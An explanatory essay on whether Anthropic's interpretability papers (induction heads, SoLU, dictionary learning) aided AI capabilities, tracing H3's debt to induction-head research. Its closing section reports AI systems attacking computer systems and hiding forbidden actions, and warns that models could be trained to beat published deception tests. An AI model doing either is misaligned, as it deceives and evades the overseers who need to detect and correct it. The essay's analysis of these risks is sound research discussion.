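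In the speech, Olah accepted the general premise of Habryka's objection, though he wasn't discussing the publication of research and didn't say that these pressures had changed his team's work. That concession makes the objection harder to answer by appealing to the interpretability team's good intentions. As a remedy, Olah asked for outside criticism, from "informed critics who will tell the labs when we are failing". To judge how Anthropic applies its publication rule, such critics would need to know something about the results it has withheld.

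## What three published results show: induction heads, SoLU and dictionary learning

Nobody outside Anthropic can check how it handled the results it withheld, but anyone can read the ones it published. Olah worked on three that bear directly on his argument. Another team used the first, on induction heads, to design a new kind of language model. The second, SoLU, was an attempt to build models that people could read more easily. The third, dictionary learning, is a method for finding readable parts in a model after it has been trained, without changing it.

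The publication of these results doesn't show how Anthropic decided to release them. Olah described the company's case-by-case rule in the present tense in March 2023, so his comment doesn't establish that Anthropic already followed it in 2022, when the first two papers came out.

### Induction heads

Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that move information from one token (a word or piece of a word) to another. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, by Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), is about induction heads, which are attention heads that continue patterns from earlier in the text.

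Suppose a model's input is "The cat sat on the mat. The cat". A head in an early layer adds information to each token about the token before it, so the model's representation of "sat" records that "cat" preceded it. At the second "cat", a head in a later layer attends to "sat", because it followed the first "cat", and makes "sat" a more likely prediction. The same steps then produce "on the mat". They work for any tokens, so the model can continue a sequence that never appeared in its training data.

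Olsson and colleagues thought induction heads might account for most in-context learning, the improvement in a model's predictions as it reads more of a text. They studied 34 transformers during training. In every model with more than one layer, most of this ability appeared in a short period early on, at the same time as the induction heads. When they disabled the heads in small models, in-context learning fell sharply. For large models they had only correlational evidence. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) supports the causal claim for somewhat bigger models. Without their induction heads, models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters did no better than chance at predicting artificial token sequences, and a model of 3 billion did much worse. Disabling the same number of other heads made little difference.

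This could show anyone trying to replace the transformer which ability the replacement would need. The paper also describes a small design change that lets a model gain the ability more easily. Attention finds tokens by comparing a query with each token's "key", and Olsson and colleagues blended each key with the key of the token before it. A one-layer model could then form induction heads, which an ordinary one-layer model can't do, and a two-layer model formed them sooner. They made the change to test whether the heads cause in-context learning, but it could also help someone design a better architecture.

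The safety discussion in "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" covers abilities that appear suddenly, behaviour that changes within a single prompt, and models that may run their own hidden optimisation process. It doesn't mention the possibility that the findings could help people build stronger models.

### What H3 took from them

Attention compares every token with every earlier one, so the computation it needs grows with the square of the text's length. A state space model instead carries a fixed-size summary, or state, from one token to the next. If uᵢ is the input at step i, the state is xᵢ = Axᵢ₋₁ + Buᵢ and the output is yᵢ = Cxᵢ + Duᵢ, where the matrices A, B, C and D are learned in training. This takes much less computation for long texts, but in 2022 such models were worse than transformers at language.

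To find out why, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, tested both kinds of model on two toy tasks. They cited Olsson and colleagues for the tasks' importance to in-context learning. In the induction task, the model must recall which token followed a special marker. In the associative recall task, it sees pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1", then "a" again, and must answer "2". The existing state space models did badly on the first task and imperfectly on the second.

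Their new layer, H3, computes Q ⊙ SSM_diag(SSM_shift(K) ⊙ V), where Q, K and V are projections of the input and ⊙ is element-by-element multiplication. In the example, when "2" arrives, the shift part still holds the previous token, "a", and the first multiplication passes "2" to the diagonal part, which stores it. When "a" appears again, the second multiplication outputs the stored "2". This is close to what a pair of attention heads does in an induction circuit.

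The table shows Fu and colleagues' results for two-layer models on the toy tasks and for models of about 125 million parameters on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

| Model | Induction task | Associative recall | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| S4D (state space) | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 |
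| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 100% | 100% | 20.6 |

H3 closed most of the gap. A hybrid that kept two attention layers reached 19.6 and beat the transformer. Fu and colleagues trained hybrids of up to 2.7 billion parameters. Without examples in the prompt, the largest averaged 56.8% on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, and the better of two transformers of that size scored 55.5%. A 1.3-billion-parameter hybrid generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a transformer.

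The hybrids are weaker evidence that interpretability helped. Adding two attention layers to Gated State Spaces, which had failed the induction task, lowered its perplexity to 19.8, almost the same as the H3 hybrid's. A model with some attention apparently gains little from a layer designed to imitate induction heads. The improvement of three to four points in the version without attention better measures what the toy tasks contributed.

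### How much credit interpretability deserves

In September 2023, the forum post *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* presented H3 as a real example of a danger that had been mostly theoretical. It also mentioned H3's successor, Hyena, whose designers had credited the induction heads paper among other research. The post's author didn't expect either architecture to bring advanced AI much closer, but took the risks of publishing more seriously because of these examples.

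One reply, apparently by Lawrence Chan, said that researchers had credited interpretability for advances before, but that to his knowledge none of those advances had contributed to state-of-the-art models. He didn't think H3 should change anyone's mind much, but he said a single success could have a very large effect, much as he and Hobbhahn had warned before.

Another commenter thought it was unfair to count failed capability advances, since interpretability had led to equally few improvements in alignment. This commenter expected capabilities researchers to get more out of any given finding, because there are more of them and their work is easier. Someone else disagreed, replying that if there are already many ways to make models more capable, one more may add little, while a single workable approach to a harder problem could be hugely valuable.

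Fu and colleagues had other sources too. They modelled the layer loosely on linear attention, an approximation of ordinary attention that takes less compute, and took the starting values of its diagonal part from HiPPO, a method for compressing a sequence's history. Associative recall comes from a 2016 paper by Jimmy Ba and others, so Fu's team might have found the same weakness without Anthropic's research. But the induction heads paper gave them a reason to think these failures mattered. They confirmed to Hobbhahn and Chan that the paper was important, so the citation was more than a courtesy.

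The post's author also thought this type of architecture was unlikely to become the state of the art, but it has since done better than that suggests. The survey *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025) places H3 between the early state space models and Mamba, a later family whose layers can adjust to each token. According to the survey, H3's software for graphics chips was also a direct ancestor of later versions. Companies have adopted the approach. The references of *Mambalaya* (2026), a paper on making such models run faster, include Mistral's Codestral Mamba, the attention-free Falcon Mamba, and the hybrids Jamba and Nemotron-H. In *Mamba-3* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model beats a transformer of the same size by 2.2 points on language tests.

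That is still a small model by current standards, and several of the released systems keep some attention layers. Not all of Mamba's success came from interpretability, because its designers had to overcome limits that H3 still had, and the work on induction heads didn't contribute to the software. But Chan's reassurance that such advances don't last is harder to accept now than in 2023.

### SoLU and the problem of superposition

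Induction heads are fairly easy to study because researchers can analyse attention without knowing what individual neurons mean. MLP layers, the other main part of a transformer, are harder to study because many of their neurons respond to several unrelated things. A neuron in an image model did the same, responding to cat heads, the fronts of cars, and paws.

Superposition is one explanation. A layer with n neurons can hold only n features at right angles to one another, but it can hold more if they overlap slightly. For example, two neurons can represent three features as directions 120 degrees apart. If one feature is active with strength 1, the values along the three directions are 1, −½ and −½, so ignoring negative values identifies it correctly. If two are active with strength 1, the value for each is only ½. This interference does little harm if features rarely occur together, so a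 network can gain by storing many rare features this way, although no single neuron then has a clear meaning.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried to discourage this by changing the activation function, the formula that turns a neuron's input into its output. Dario Amodei and Olah drafted the paper and managed the project. The new function is

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x),

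where softmax divides the exponential of each entry by the sum of all the exponentials. For x = (4, 1, 4, 1), the exponentials are about 54.6, 2.7, 54.6 and 2.7, which add up to 114.6. The softmax is therefore about (0.476, 0.024, 0.476, 0.024), and multiplying by x gives (1.9, 0.02, 1.9, 0.02). The large values have almost eliminated the small ones.

The function also shrinks a feature less when it is on a single neuron than when it is spread over several. A vector of length 4 on one neuron, (4, 0, 0, 0), becomes about (3.8, 0, 0, 0) and keeps 95% of its length. A vector of the same length spread over four neurons, (2, 2, 2, 2), becomes (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and keeps 25%.

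To test the result, some of the researchers looked at text on which a neuron fired strongly and spent one or two minutes deciding whether a single idea explained at least 80% of the strongest firings. They didn't know which model each neuron came from. In models of 1 to 40 layers, the share of neurons that passed rose from about 35% to 60% with SoLU. In the 64-layer model, with about 50 billion parameters, it rose only from 33% to 42%. The researchers tested 60 neurons from each model, so about 25 passed with SoLU and 20 without it, a difference that could easily be chance.

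### A readable model that costs nothing

On its own, SoLU made a model perform like one 30–50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues recovered the lost performance by adding LayerNorm, an operation that rescales a layer's activations. With LayerNorm, SoLU models performed like ordinary models between 0.95 and 1.05 times their size, and training slowed by less than 1%.

They wanted no loss of performance because training the largest language models already cost millions of dollars, and a company that adopted a less efficient design would have to spend millions more to get an equally good model. They thought this would be "a tough sell" even for a dramatic gain in interpretability. They aimed to find designs that compete with the best models and are much easier to understand, and to persuade others to use them. This resembles the deliberate design Olah had hoped for in 2019, except that its purpose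 was to make models easier to understand at the same level of capability.

SoLU therefore didn't give capabilities researchers a better model, but the paper could have given them ideas, because it also contains evidence about how networks store information and what their early, middle and late layers do. For instance, early layers often combine pieces of words into whole words, and late layers split them up again for output. The paper doesn't discuss whether any of this might speed up AI, and Anthropic doesn't appear to have published such a discussion since. The paper's reasoning about performance concerns whether companies would adopt SoLU, not whether the paper was safe to release.

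The repair also brought back part of the original problem. LayerNorm enlarges small activations, so features that SoLU had suppressed could still affect the output. Someone who looked only at the readable neurons might wrongly think they understood everything. Elhage and colleagues later added a note that they had become more pessimistic about their test, because a neuron can have one clear meaning when it fires strongly and several when it fires weakly.

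In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Olah and his colleague Adam Jermyn wrote that SoLU "wasn't the right approach to that specific problem". They were still interested in readable designs, and announced a small working group on architecture that would be shared by the interpretability team and the Pretraining team, which trains Anthropic's models. The stated purpose was to save interpretability researchers effort later. But this kind of arrangement also gives those researchers an easy way to share what they know with the people who build models, without publishing anything.

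Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, who studied InceptionV1 in the field's early years, now doubts that superposition was the problem in that model at all. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which he calls a working hypothesis, he blames flaws in the architecture and weak tools. He reports that 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret, at the same model size and on the same data, with changes that other researchers had designed to make deep networks learn better. If he is right, ordinary capabilities research made networks easier to interpret by accident, the opposite of the trade-off that SoLU's designers were trying to avoid.

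### Dictionary learning

Dictionary learning trains a second, simpler network, a sparse autoencoder, on the activations of a finished model. Given activations x, the autoencoder computes a long list of feature strengths, f = ReLU(Wₑx + bₑ), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. It then approximates x from these strengths as x̂ = W_d f + b_d. Training minimises the error ‖x − x̂‖² plus a penalty on the feature strengths, weighted by λ. The penalty forces the autoencoder to represent each activation with a few features from a large dictionary.

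Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity*, published in October 2023, applied dictionary learning to a one-layer transformer. It split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, which represented things such as DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. A human evaluator found the features far easier to interpret than the neurons, without knowing which was which. Turning a feature up changed the model's output in predictable ways. *Scaling Monosemanticity*, published in May 2024, extended the method to Claude 3 Sonnet and found features that seemed relevant to safety.

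Raising λ leaves fewer features active at a time, which makes the description easier for people to follow but omits more of what the model does. In its April 2024 update, Anthropic reported results for a dictionary of 131,072 features trained on a one-layer model. With λ = 2, about 100 features were active at a time and the reconstruction preserved 98% of the layer's contribution to the model's predictions. With λ = 10, 20 features were active and the reconstruction preserved 91%.

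Anthropic shared the method in detail. The same update gives the equations, learning rate, batch size and number of training steps. Another update, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (January 2025), replaces them with an improved recipe. The team hoped its description of the recipe would be "a useful starting point for external groups". Readers could also browse the first paper's features online. Claude's weights aren't public, so outsiders can use the recipe on other models but can't repeat the work on Sonnet.

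This stated reason for sharing concerns only the benefit to other researchers. Neither recipe comes with an estimate of its possible effect on capabilities.

Hobbhahn and Chan had considered that question before either paper appeared. In a footnote to *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, they wrote that a sparse-coding solution to superposition was less likely to advance capabilities than a fundamental insight into transformers that let people decode superposed features everywhere. Dictionary learning is a sparse-coding solution. It describes a trained model without changing its efficiency, whereas an explanation of why transformers store features as they do might suggest a better way to store them.

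A commenter on the H3 case study mostly expected solving superposition to do more harm than good. The commenter did expect large short-term benefits for alignment, and thought the balance would be better if advanced AI was close, presumably because capabilities researchers would have less time to exploit the solution.

Any capability gain from dictionary learning may also look different from H3. When Anthropic announced *Towards Monosemanticity*, it hoped eventually to monitor and steer models from the inside, making them safe and reliable enough for businesses and society to adopt. A model that does what its developer wants is both safer and a better product. Such a gain would be hard to trace because it could improve a commercial model without a new architecture that others would notice.

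### Releases since 2025

The team has continued to publish often. RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, an automated copy of its feed, lists two papers from March 2025 on circuit tracing, which follows the steps a model takes in answering a single prompt. One presents the method and the other applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then a production model. Anthropic also released tools for tracing circuits in models with public weights. Releasing tools goes further than publishing a method, because people can use them without rebuilding the method themselves.

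Papers from 2026 describe emotion concepts that influence Claude Sonnet 4.5's output, a way of training Claude to translate its internal state into ordinary language, and a small set of internal representations that Claude can report on and reason with. Work on dictionary learning continues, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for June 2026 includes a new variety of sparse autoencoder.

But the team's priorities have changed. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December that the team had historically aimed mainly to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. Over the past year it had moved towards research likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models are getting better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning, and Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier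 Claude models. Reading what models write may therefore reveal less. Another reason is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what led to this.

The commenter who worried about superposition had recommended a similar change in 2023. This person argued that exploratory research produces many kinds of findings, most of them more useful for capabilities, while research aimed at a specific alignment problem mainly helps with that problem. Lindsey's reasons concern urgent safety needs, but the change could have the same effect on acceleration. However, a different risk becomes more important. Hobbhahn and Chan had warned that developers might train models against published tests for deception, and methods for detecting hidden misbehaviour are such tests.
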